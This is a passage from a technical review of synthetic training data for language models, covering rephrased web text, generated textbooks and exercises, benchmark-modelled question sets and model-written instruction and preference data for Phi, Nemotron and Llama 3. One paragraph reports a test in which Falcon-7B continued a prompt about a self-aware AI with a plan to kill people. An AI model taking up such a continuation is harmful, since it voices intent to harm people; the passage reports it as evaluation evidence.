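where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited data, and B and β determine how quickly the loss approaches it. They fitted the three constants to their results for each mixture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 3 and β is 0.3 for both kinds of data, with D in billions, but that E is 2.6 for web text and 2.5 for the mixture. Web text then needs about 13B tokens to reach the loss that the mixture reaches in 10B, a speed-up of 1.3 times. To match what the mixture reaches in 1,000B tokens, it needs about 2,800B. The advantage has more than doubled with no change to the data.

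A figure of 5 to 10 times is therefore hard to apply to another training run. It also depends on the baseline. Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web pages, which few developers would now use, and a well-filtered corpus would leave less room for improvement. They checked their formula against runs of 200 billion tokens, and the curves beyond that, up to 8 trillion, are extrapolations.

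They also searched for the best proportion and found it was about 30% for polished rewrites. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the larger ones. They tested 20% and 50% in this search but nothing in between, so the 30% is best read as a rough estimate. The main experiments did include 33%, which gave results close to those for 67%.

Niklaus and colleagues found that mixtures with 60% to 80% synthetic text scored best, and that any proportion from 10% to 90% improved on web text. Their results differ from those of Kang and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts a broad range of human writing, which favours training on human writing. Niklaus and colleagues used question-and-answer benchmarks, which favour training on text that resembles the benchmarks. The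 studies therefore don't give a single best proportion for developers who want a model to do both.

There is stronger evidence that some original text is needed. In the 2026 study, mixing original and synthetic text beat purely synthetic training for all four of the team's new prompts. The difference was large for tutorials (14.3 against 12.3) and negligible for mathematical problems (15.3 against 15.2).

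Kang and colleagues also tested textbook-style text, which the same Mistral model wrote from keywords instead of a web page. Training on this text alone gave clearly worse results than training on web text. A mixture with 67% textbook text also did worse, and one with 33% overtook web text only after about 20B tokens. In small runs, the best share of textbook text was often below 5%. Because the generator was the same, these results are good evidence that much of the benefit of rephrasing comes from the source page. They are weaker evidence against generated textbooks in general, since a 7B model contains far less knowledge than the generators used for models such as Microsoft's Phi-4.

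### The size of the generator

Four groups tested whether better models produce better training data when they rephrase web pages, and none found a steady improvement beyond a fairly low threshold of model quality.

| Study | Generators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maini, Seto and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 13B | The two smaller models gave lower perplexity than Vicuna |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3 at 3B, 8B and 70B | 8B beat 3B; 70B was no better than 8B and sometimes worse |
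| Maini, Dorna and colleagues | Llama 3 at 1B, 3B and 8B | 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | 13.8, 15.3, 15.1, 14.7 and 14.8 |

The groups disagree about the threshold, which could be 1B, 3B or 8B parameters depending on the prompt and the test. Niklaus and colleagues found that a more demanding prompt, which asks the generator to analyse and plan before rewriting, did benefit from a 4B model. Most of the models trained on the output were also small. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a 6.2B model, text from the 12B generator scored slightly higher than text from the 1B one (17.1 against 16.9), but the gap is no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

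A model's general ability predicted the quality of its rewrites no better than its size did. Maini, Dorna and colleagues compared four generators with 7B to 14B parameters. OLMo 2 had the lowest benchmark score of the four and produced the most useful text, although the best and worst results were only a point apart. In the 2026 study, SmolLM2, a 1.7B model from Hugging Face, was the best rewriter by a clear margin. Its developers had included rewriting tasks in its instruction data, and Niklaus and colleagues think this explains the result.

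Small generators also reduce the compute needed. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486B tokens, in about 14,700 GPU hours. They estimate that the earlier ReWire project, which used Llama 3.3 70B, took about 352,000 GPU hours to produce 400B tokens.

A developer therefore has little reason to use its newest and strongest model for rephrasing. An old, small model from another company will do, which is consistent with the choices behind WRAP and Nemotron-CC. The model trained on the rephrased text then picks up the generator's phrasing and way of organising text far more than any advanced ability. FinePhrase could become an exception to the use of outside generators, because if Hugging Face trains its next SmolLM on it, an earlier SmolLM will have written hundreds of billions of the new model's training tokens.

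### Training when human text runs short

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) studied rephrasing where it is most attractive, when a developer has enough computing power to train on much more text than exists. They gave each model only a tenth of the human text that would be ideal for its size. A 400M-parameter model received 0.8B tokens instead of 8B, a 1.1B-parameter model received 2.2B, and a 2B-parameter model received 4B.

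Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, alternates between training a model and improving the generator that rewrites web pages for it. The model first trains on the human text and an initial set of rewrites until it stops improving. Yu and Xiong then adjusted the generator by reinforcement learning, had it rewrite the same human pages again, and added the new versions to the training set. The model resumed training, and they repeated the cycle until a new round no longer helped, which took three rounds.

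Three rewards guide the generator. A quality reward favours clear and coherent text, and a faithfulness reward favours text that stays close to the source. The influence reward has three times the weight of either and aims at what the model hasn't yet learned:

influence = loss on the rewritten text now − loss on it after training on reference examples.

The reference examples are a separate set of language tasks called FLAN. If training a model on those tasks makes a rewritten page easier for it to predict, the page presumably has something in common with what the model learned from them. The generator gets a higher reward for writing pages like that.

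Yu and Xiong measure the benefit in effective tokens, the amount of new human text that would have given the same result in one pass. SynPro yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the human text. At the two larger sizes, it also beat training on an equivalent amount of distinct human text.

These results show that a model can train on a page several times and still leave much of it unlearned, but they are weaker evidence about the largest models. The generator began as OLMo 2 1B, which had already trained on far more text than the few billion tokens available to the student. A leading developer that had used up the world's text would have no generator trained on more text than its student. Yu and Xiong's faithfulness reward reduces this problem by discouraging the generator from adding information that isn't on the page, but the generator's extra training still affects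 how it explains the page.

SynPro also combines two of the relationships between generator and successor. An outside generator writes all the text, but checkpoints of the student determine which texts are rewarded, so the student influences its own training data.

### Invented facts and uniform text

The most obvious danger is that the generator changes the facts. Su and colleagues say they did not check the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC for accuracy or faithfulness to the source pages. In one test, they replaced low-quality pages with rewritten versions and trained an 8B model on a trillion tokens. The average over ten benchmarks rose from 52.5% to 54.0%, but MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. They suggest that false information in the rewrites may be responsible, though a drop of about one point in a single run could also be chance.

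Automatic checks are improving but remain rough. For ordinary rephrasing, Yu and Xiong required a minimum similarity in meaning, a similar structure, and a length of no more than 1.25 times the original. A rewrite that changed 1987 to 1978 would probably pass all three checks. For question-and-answer pairs and other new formats, they trained a small model to judge whether the rewrite was faithful to the original. It was right 95% of the time on their test examples, and at that rate it would misjudge 50 million texts in a billion. They used this model in training the generator.

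A developer can also limit a model to simple edits instead of letting it rewrite pages freely. *RePro* (2025), an earlier paper by Yu and Xiong, describes a system called ProX, in which Llama 3 70B wrote short editing programs for a sample of pages and a 0.3B model was then trained to edit the rest in the same way. The programs can only perform operations such as deleting a line or tidying its format. The system can therefore damage a page, but it has almost no way to add an invented fact. It also can't turn a blog post into a set of exam questions, and much of the measured benefit of rewriting comes from changes of that kind.

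Uniformity is harder to notice, because each text may look fine on its own. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 math problems written by SmolLM2 with 1,000 written by Qwen3, both with 1.7B parameters. Every Qwen3 text had a proper problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet training on SmolLM2's texts produced the better model. Of the Qwen3 texts, 115 began with the same wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. In a sample of 10,000, more than three quarters of Qwen3's texts began with the same word.

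The researchers call this *template collapse* and blame it for the weaker results. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, but the two generators differ in other ways, and across their data the link between rigid formatting and poor results was modest (a correlation of −0.29). Whatever the cause, a check that rewards correct formatting would have scored the worse corpus higher.

Text rewritten in a single format also seems to lose its value sooner. Maini, Dorna and colleagues trained 1B-parameter models for a trillion tokens. The gains from a single question-and-answer format levelled off, and by the end only the model trained with BeyondWeb, which mixes formats, was still extending its lead over ordinary web text.

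Including original pages alongside rewritten ones restores some of the variety that rewriting removes. Maini, Seto and colleagues found that models trained without the original pages were noticeably worse at predicting several kinds of real text, including books, philosophy papers and Hacker News discussions. The rewritten pages had few of the tags, special characters and irregular styles that such text contains. Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages it came from. They saw no sign that training on rephrased data caused *model collapse*, the gradual loss of variety when models train on other models' output. But their experiments covered only one generation of models, and the generator rewrote ordinary web pages, most of them presumably written by people.

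## Textbooks, exercises and questions written from prompts

A developer can prompt a model to write a new lesson, exercise or exam question instead of rephrasing an existing page. Most of the content then comes from what the model learned in its own training. The prompt usually includes a *seed*, a small piece of material that sets the subject, such as a topic, a fact, a snippet of code or an existing question.

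*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why Microsoft generated so much new material for its Phi-4 model when web text was available. The first is that a person may work out a problem elsewhere and put the final answer at the top of the solution, so next-token training requires the model to produce the answer before any of the working. A language model generates a solution one token at a time, so each step follows from the text before it. The second is style. If a fact appears only in forum posts, the model learns to expect it there and is less likely to produce it in a conversation.

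### Designing for variety

When Microsoft built its small programming model phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues warned that simply prompting a model for a textbook or exercises would produce very repetitive data, because language models tend to write the most probable text. Repeating the prompt doesn't help much. If one in ten requests for a Python exercise produces a factorial function, a million requests will produce about 100,000 of them.

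The usual way to make generated text more varied is to randomize the prompt. Gunasekar and colleagues took the idea from TinyStories, where each story had to include a few words picked at random from a fixed list. They varied the topic and intended reader for phi-1's textbooks, and the function name for its exercises.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes data made with and without this kind of constraint. For one set of Python problems, NVIDIA used prompts as short as "Write a function" and got many duplicates. It then had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b give each problem a short title and used the titles to find and remove the repeats. For a much larger set, it compiled 91 programming concepts and asked the smaller gpt-oss-20b for up to five problems on each combination of up to four concepts. The number of combinations is

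C(91,1) + C(91,2) + C(91,3) + C(91,4) = 2,798,341,

where C(91,k) is the number of ways to choose k concepts from 91. Five problems for each comes to 14 million, which is also the number of problems that NVIDIA reports, so it seems to have used every combination. This guarantees 2.8 million different prompts but not 14 million different problems, since the generator can still write nearly the same exercise for two similar prompts.

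Other seeds work in the same way:

| Seed | Text written from it | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| A topic and a term, such as inflation and the inflation rate | Economics questions with worked solutions | Nemotron 3 Super |
| A random persona, letters and logical symbols | Formal logic problems | Nemotron 3 Super |
| A competitive programming problem and a concept from physics, chemistry or mathematics | Harder programming problems that combine the two | Nemotron 3 Nano |
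| A web page with undergraduate-level mathematics or above | A textbook section with definitions and examples | Nemotron 3 Nano |

Seeds taken from human documents need to be spread across subjects too, because the web covers some subjects far more heavily than others. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes filtering a web corpus down to about 14 million advanced scientific texts. NVIDIA then ordered them by taking documents from each field in turn, and from each subfield within it, so that a cut-off anywhere in the list would keep a wide range of topics. It used the first 4.5 million. It gave each text, or an excerpt, to Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, which wrote a difficult question that could be answered without the text.

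In a separate step, the same model answered the question without seeing the document. This produced 4.3 million questions with reasoning and answers, about 31.7B tokens in total. The human text influences only what the question is about, and Qwen3 writes the entire answer. The answer filters that NVIDIA lists check length and the model's mannerisms but not correctness.

### Drafts, critiques and checks

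An exercise written from a single prompt is often too easy. Abdin and colleagues therefore had a model criticise and rewrite its own drafts for some of Phi-4's training data. In one example, the model starts from an excerpt of a scientific article about stress and DNA methylation, a chemical change that affects how active a gene is.

1. The model wrote a multiple-choice question about the excerpt.
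2. A critique scored the question 1 for requiring outside knowledge and 2 for the plausibility of the wrong options, and it suggested concepts to bring in.
3. The model wrote a new question about the stress hormone cortisol.
4. Another critique judged this one still too easy for advanced undergraduates, and the model started on a third version.

The procedure made the question more technical but not necessarily better. The option marked correct in the second version is that cortisol's role "enriches research paradigms", which is too vague to be right or wrong. A critique from the same kind of model can miss such a problem because nothing outside the model determines what the answer should be.

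Some of Phi-4's other exercises do have an answer that comes from outside the model. In *instruction reversal*, the model reads existing code and writes an instruction that could have led to it. The training example then puts the instruction first and the code second. The team kept only pairs where code regenerated from the instruction was close to the original. In fill-in-the-middle exercises, the team deleted part of a human-written text, had the model reason about what was missing, and used the deleted part as the answer key. For other code, automated tests checked the solutions.

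Abdin and colleagues also filtered questions from websites and forums by having a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, which suggested that it was too easy, or if none agreed, which suggested that it was too hard or unclear. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct. Human-written questions worked substantially better than synthetic ones in their tests, so they collected tens of millions of problems from people, although the project was built on synthetic data.

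### From phi-1 to Phi-4

In the Phi series, generated text grew from a supplement into the largest part of the training mix. For phi-1, released in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated just under 1B tokens of Python textbooks and about 180M tokens of exercises. The other 6B tokens were filtered human code. After training on the textbooks and filtered code, the model scored 29% on the HumanEval programming test. Fine-tuning on the exercises raised its score to 50.6%, although they were less than 3% of the data. GPT-3.5's reported score was 47%, so phi-1 slightly outperformed the model that generated its training data on this narrow task. Gunasekar and colleagues withheld some details of the generation process for commercial reasons.

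Later that year, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. The team chose 20,000 topics for phi-1.5, added samples of web text to the prompts for variety, and generated about 20B new tokens. Phi-1's 6B tokens of filtered code were the only training text not written by a model. Training ran for 150B tokens, 80% from the new synthetic set and the rest from phi-1's data. If the team sampled phi-1's data evenly, about 83% of the training tokens were synthetic.

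Li and colleagues trained a comparison model the same size as phi-1.5 on filtered web pages and code. It scored below 3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while phi-1.5 reached 40.2% by writing short programs to solve them. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday plausibility, both models scored about 48%. Phi-1.5's advantage was therefore largest on tasks that resemble textbook exercises.

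The choice of topics also affected what the model wrote about itself. Li and colleagues gave several models the start of a sentence about what an AI would do after becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B, which was trained on web text, continued with a plan to kill people. phi-1.5 continued with an attempt to understand human motives, then drifted into a lesson on theory of mind, one of the subjects of its synthetic textbooks. On 86 prompts designed to draw out harmful text, the team counted 34 failures for phi-1.5, 50 for Falcon-7B and 54 for Llama 2 7B. The team graded these answers itself, so the results are fairly weak evidence, but they suggest that generated textbooks can replace attitudes a model would otherwise pick up from the web.

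Phi-3 brought back a large amount of human text. Most of its training used filtered web pages, and a later phase used mainly synthetic data. For Phi-4, a 14B-parameter model, Abdin and colleagues created 50 types of synthetic dataset with about 400B tokens in total. They trained the model on roughly 10 trillion tokens in these proportions:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes | Tokens seen |
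|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3T | 1.2 | 1.5T |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290B | 5.2 | 1.5T |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290B | 13.8 | 4T |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820B | 2.4 | 2T |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580B | 1.7 | 1T |

The last column is the share multiplied by 10 trillion, and dividing it by the unique tokens gives the number of passes. The 290B tokens of exercises, discussions and similar material made up 9% of the distinct text but 40% of the training tokens. Adding rewritten web pages brings the synthetic share to 55%, and the true figure is higher because the code row includes an unknown amount of generated code. Some of that code may also explain why the total of 400B tokens matches neither 290B nor the 580B that includes rewritten pages.

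Nearly 14 passes is a lot, since repeated web text loses much of its value after about four. In earlier tests, Abdin and colleagues compared models trained on four passes over a synthetic dataset with models trained on 12, filling the rest of the training budget with new web text. The 12-pass models did better on MMLU, even though they saw less new web text.

They also tried leaving out web pages altogether. A 13B model trained only on synthetic text, with more than 20 passes over each source, beat Phi-3 by 12.1 points on HumanEval and 4.9 on MATH, a set of competition problems. But it scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training, that gap shrank to 7.7 points. The model apparently learned methods well from generated exercises but missed many facts, some of which the rewritten pages supplied.

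In the Phi-4 team's trials with 7B models, mixes with more synthetic text than the final one scored slightly higher on average, but the team kept the web pages to preserve factual knowledge. These results look much more favourable to generated textbooks than those of Kang and colleagues, but the Phi-4 team had a stronger generator and judged its mixes mainly by exams.

### Whether Phi-4 surpassed its teacher

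Abdin and colleagues call OpenAI's GPT-4o the teacher of Phi-4 and claim that the student substantially surpasses it on questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. The claim is based mainly on the first two rows here:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
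| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's internal test) | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

So the claim holds for two prominent tests, but GPT-4o remains ahead on most others, including one that Microsoft's team wrote to measure the skills it considered important. Phi-4's lead on GPQA is about 11 questions out of the 198 in the version used. The SimpleQA score slightly exaggerates Phi-4's weakness, because later training taught the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and the scoring method doesn't reward that.

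Phi-4's lead over GPT-4o on GPQA also appeared late in training. Phi-4 scored 47.3 after supervised fine-tuning, which was below GPT-4o. It moved ahead with 53.6 after the first round of preference tuning and reached 56.1 after the second. On MATH, it was already ahead after fine-tuning, at 77.1. The textbooks and exercises used in pretraining therefore can't fully explain its lead on GPQA's science questions.

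Phi-4 might also have scored well because it had memorised test questions. Abdin and colleagues removed training documents that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks, but they acknowledge that this can miss reworded questions. The American mathematics competitions of November 2024 provide better evidence because they took place after all the training data had been collected. Phi-4 outscored much larger models on these competitions, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its mathematical results, though it could still explain its science results.

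A student can beat its teacher without any mystery if the developer selects among the teacher's answers. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one that most of them give, the chance of keeping the right one changes like this:

| Answers sampled | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
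| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

When the generator is usually right, voting produces training text more accurate than its typical answer, and the student can learn to give in one attempt what the generator reaches only by pooling 25 attempts. Voting makes the data worse on questions the generator usually gets wrong. Tests for code and answer keys taken from human text don't have this weakness, because they check an answer against something other than the generator's other answers.

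Phi-4 was also trained on trillions of tokens of human text, and far more intensively on STEM reasoning than a general assistant might be, so its training plausibly went beyond imitation. It is unclear how much the checking contributed, because the Phi-4 Technical Report doesn't compare models trained on checked and unchecked versions of the same data.

Microsoft's later disclosures add little about the textbooks and exercises. Its public summary of Phi-4's training data (Microsoft, 2025) puts the text at between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, a range wide enough to include phi-1's training data too. The summary confirms that the data extends the set used for Phi-3, so text that a model wrote for one Phi can help to train the next. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model that Microsoft made by fine-tuning Phi-4 on carefully chosen prompts. Because it started from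 Phi-4's parameters, this model kept what Phi-4 had learned from synthetic data without a new pretraining corpus.

### The question sets for Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA uses written exercises on a larger scale and for more specific purposes in its recent models. One of its earlier collections contained science and mathematics questions that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had generated over several rounds from a set of good examples. Some of the new questions were harder than the originals. NVIDIA says it used the same collection to add MMLU-style questions. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550B-parameter model, the company produced several more sets.

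The broadest of them starts from public benchmarks, many of which have a training split for practice and a test split for measuring the result. NVIDIA used questions from the training splits as seeds to generate new ones with the same task, difficulty and answer format. The new questions cover science, code, common sense, logic, reading and other subjects, and many include the knowledge or reasoning needed for the answer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* doesn't name their generator.

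To create factual questions, NVIDIA extracted informative statements from Wikipedia articles and gave each one, with its context, to a 30B-parameter Qwen3 model, which wrote a short-answer or multiple-choice question. One example asks how many times the Red Army formed its 10th Tank Corps. The answers come from a human source, unlike those to the science questions for Nemotron 3 Nano. The larger Qwen3-235B wrote out reasoning for questions about moral scenarios.

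The legal sets are the most varied. Qwen3-235B summarised 5.4 million court opinions and wrote questions about federal regulations and terms of service. It also sorted paragraphs of judgments into seven types, such as facts, rule and conclusion, and NVIDIA balanced the number of examples of each. NVIDIA created questions about *diversity jurisdiction*, which depends on whether the opposing parties in a US lawsuit come from different states, by filling templates with random names, states and types of claim. Qwen3 then reworded some of the results. Templates can guarantee a correct answer because the program that fills in the states can also check whether they differ.

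NVIDIA tested the main sets by adding them to 100B tokens of further training on other Nemotron checkpoints:

| Data added | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions modelled on benchmarks | GPQA | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| | Code, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| | Common sense, average | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| | Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Questions about facts | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.24 | 50.16 |
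| Legal texts and questions | LegalBench | 64.6 | 74.7 |

Three gains of about ten points are very large for such a short, late stage of training. The SimpleQA scores are not comparable with Phi-4's because NVIDIA converted the questions to multiple choice, which lets a model score by guessing.

The same method doesn't always help as much. For Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3 wrote 3.5 million questions modelled on MMLU's training material, DeepSeek-V3 answered each one several times, and NVIDIA kept the majority answer. Adding 1B tokens of this data raised the MMLU score only from 77.22 to 77.51. The score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 53.3 to 56.7, equivalent to one more correct answer out of 30.

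### Practice for the test

Training on such data could raise a model's test score faster than the general ability the score is meant to represent. To limit this risk, NVIDIA generated questions only from training splits, not from the held-out test questions. This keeps a model from training on lightly reworded versions of the questions later used to test it, but the training data may still resemble the test closely enough to inflate the score.

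The GPQA result gives some reason to suspect this. Guessing among its four options would score about 25%, so the model started only six points above chance. Part of the 11-point gain could come from learning how to handle hard multiple-choice questions. If the model had simply become much better at science, its score on MMLU-Pro, another difficult exam with many science questions, should probably have risen by more than 1.8 points. But the code and common-sense averages also went up, so the benefit wasn't confined to one benchmark.

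The legal data was designed even more closely around its test. One of the sets has LegalBench in its name, and others match LegalBench tasks, including those on diversity jurisdiction and the function of a paragraph. A 10-point gain on LegalBench is good evidence that the model learned those tasks, which may be what a law firm wants, but much weaker evidence that it would handle an unfamiliar legal problem better. The factual data has a related problem, because both it and SimpleQA consist mostly of obscure facts from Wikipedia. A model can legitimately improve by learning more of Wikipedia, but some of the generated questions may also cover the same facts as the test. NVIDIA doesn't describe checking this set for overlap.

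For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA took its 91 programming concepts from HumanEval itself, which has no training split. The cleaning steps it lists for the resulting 15 million exercises check imports and syntax, but not similarity to HumanEval's problems. It did check its smaller set of Python problems for similarity to four coding benchmarks, and removed any that were too close.

Keeping test questions out of the prompts also doesn't stop a generator from reproducing ones it was trained on. If Qwen3's training data included a benchmark's test questions from the web, it could output one in response to a seed that doesn't contain it, and NVIDIA would need to compare the output with the test to find it. Testing on questions written after the data was generated would be a better measure, as the Phi-4 team did with new competition papers. NVIDIA's ablations for these sets use established benchmarks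 instead.

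## Instruction and preference data written by models

Before a pretrained model behaves like an assistant, it needs examples of prompts with good answers. People used to write most of these examples, which is slow and expensive. Developers now have models write many of them, usually in a loop:

1. The developer collects prompts from people or has a model write them.
2. The best current model writes several answers to each prompt.
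3. A judge scores the answers. The judge can be a program that runs a test, another language model, or a *reward model*, which learns from human ratings to predict how good an answer is.
4. The best answer to each prompt goes into the SFT data. This is rejection sampling.
5. A better and a worse answer to the same prompt form a pair for preference tuning.
6. The developer trains on both sets, and the improved model writes the answers for the next round.

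Rejection sampling works when recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. If a model writes an excellent answer one time in ten, there is a 65% chance that 10 attempts include at least one, and a 96% chance that 30 attempts do. Training on the selected answers makes the model more likely to write a similar answer on its first attempt. The judge's mistakes also end up in the data, so if the judge favours long answers, the model learns to write longer ones.

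Preference tuning makes use of the worse answers too. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Meta and NVIDIA both used, each answer gets a score,

score = β × log(probability now ÷ probability before DPO),

and the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer),

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). Both scores start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the value Meta used. If training makes the better answer 148 times as likely and the worse one 148 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.31. Over an answer of 284 tokens, the average length in Meta's preference data, that means making each token of the better answer only about 1.8% more likely.

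Using a language model to write instruction data goes back to *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The team and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, then the team showed OpenAI's GPT-3 eight tasks at a time and had it write new ones, along with inputs and answers. Simple rules removed near-duplicates and malformed examples, leaving about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. Only 54% of the examples the team checked were valid in every part. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on a set of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an OpenAI model trained with human annotations. Much of the gain probably came from learning the format of a request and an answer, because the original GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point.

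### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta ran the loop six times for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In each round, annotators first talked with the current models. At each turn, they compared answers from two models, rated how much better the preferred one was, and could edit it. Meta then trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs whose answers were similar in quality. The latest Llama 3 chat model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from the annotators, and the reward model picked the best.

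Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and other data, then ran DPO mainly on the newest preference pairs. Because fine-tuning started from the pretrained model, improvements apparently carried over between rounds through the data, not the parameters.

The final SFT mix for general helpfulness looked like this:

| Type of data | Share of examples | Average tokens in the final answer |
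|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 317 |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 302 |
| Code | 14.89% | 375 |
| Exam-like questions | 8.14% | 173 |
| Other languages | 3.01% | 290 |
| Long documents | 0.11% | 741 |

Examples with long documents account for about 5% of all tokens in the mix but only 0.3% of the tokens in final answers. Meta left prompts out of the loss, so the model used these documents as context but was not trained to reproduce them.

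The report says that "most of our training data is model-generated", and the models it names as writers are versions of Llama 3:

| Data | Writer |
|---|---|
| Answers to annotators' prompts | Usually the best checkpoint from the previous round |
| Answers to coding prompts | A Llama 3 model specialised in code |
| Synthetic coding dialogues | Llama 3 and the code specialist |
| Questions and summaries for long documents | Earlier versions of Llama 3 |
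| First examples of tool use | Earlier Llama 3 checkpoints |
| Conversations with function calls over several turns | Variants of Llama 3 playing different roles |

Meta made the code specialist by branching off from the main pretraining run and continuing on 1T tokens, more than 85% of them code. The models that write this data are all checkpoints or close relatives of the model in training. Llama 2 isn't one of them, and its documented role was to help select web pages for pretraining.

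However, Meta doesn't say which models wrote the answers in each round. The first round started before a Llama 3 chat model existed, so another model may have written the earliest answers. Llama 2 is an obvious candidate, but Meta's account doesn't confirm it.

People still strongly influenced this data. Annotators supplied prompts, and their preferences trained the reward model. For tool use, they chose between individual messages or corrected them. Meta skipped rejection sampling for tool use because it brought no improvement. People wrote 2.4% of the multilingual examples specifically for Llama 3. Another 44.2% came from existing language datasets, 18.8% from rejection sampling, and 34.6% from translations of synthetic mathematical reasoning.

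One set of Llama 3's training examples depends on what the model itself had learned. To reduce invented facts, Meta took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a question about each. Llama 3 then answered each question several times and judged the answers against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal, which became the training example. Another model would get different questions wrong, so refusals based on its errors could teach Llama 3 to decline questions it can answer.

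### When the largest model gained from its own output

Meta found that its 8B and 70B models improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. In early coding experiments, though, training the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could even make the model worse.

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect no benefit from unselected output. Training on an answer *y* moves the parameters in the direction that raises log p(*y*). If the model draws its answers from its own probabilities, the average push is

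Σ p(y) × gradient of log p(y) = gradient of Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The pushes towards different answers cancel out. In practice they don't cancel perfectly, since the sample is limited and developers often adjust how the model samples, so the parameters may drift without improving.

Selecting answers removes this balance. Suppose a model solves a type of problem correctly 60% of the time:

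| Answers kept for training | Share that are correct |
|---|---|
| All of them | 60% |
| Those that pass a test which accepts 95% of correct and 20% of wrong answers | 88% |
| Those that pass a perfect test | 100% |

Meta's solution for code was to run the programs:

1. Llama 3 wrote a programming problem inspired by a random snippet of code.
2. It solved the problem in a given programming language and explained its thinking in comments.
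3. A parser and a linter checked the code for errors such as undefined variables. Llama 3 also wrote unit tests, which ran together with the solution.
4. If a check failed, Llama 3 received the error message and revised the code or the tests.
5. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check.

Llama 3 wrote both the programming solutions and the tests used to check them, and it could revise either one. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. However, if the model misread a problem, it could write a wrong program and tests that the program would pass. Meta acknowledges that the procedure doesn't guarantee correct code.

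This was one of three methods that together produced over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples:

| Method | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems with feedback from running the code | About 1M | Parser, linter and unit tests |
| Documenting, explaining and debugging existing code | About 1.2M | Llama 3 recreated the code from its own description and compared it with the original |
| Translating programs into less common languages | Not given; the total leaves about 0.5M | Parsing, compiling and running |

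Meta doesn't publish scores for the 405B model with and without feedback, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The finding comes from coding and may not apply equally to other tasks. It is consistent with Meta's use of rejection sampling, in which a reward model trained on human preferences selected among the 405B model's answers. Both methods add information that the model's answers alone don't contain.

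Stricter filtering can make the later model worse. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded some code answers for correctness and style, and Meta at first kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, found a similar problem with two open SFT datasets, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate samples of both and combined only the highest-rated examples. A Llama model trained on this selection did slightly better at grade-school mathematics than one trained on a sample of Tulu 3, but worse at following instructions and much worse at programming. The selected set was about 20% smaller, which may explain some of the loss. Their final mixture, selected by type of task as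 well as by quality, matched or beat the original datasets on key benchmarks with 14% fewer examples than Tulu 3.

### Nemotron-4 340B and the 98% figure

In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA states that its pipeline generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference tuning. This is one of the highest published figures for synthetic post-training data, and it doesn't cover the 9 trillion tokens of pretraining.

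The sizes of the training sets make it possible to check the percentage roughly. The scores show the model's performance after each stage:

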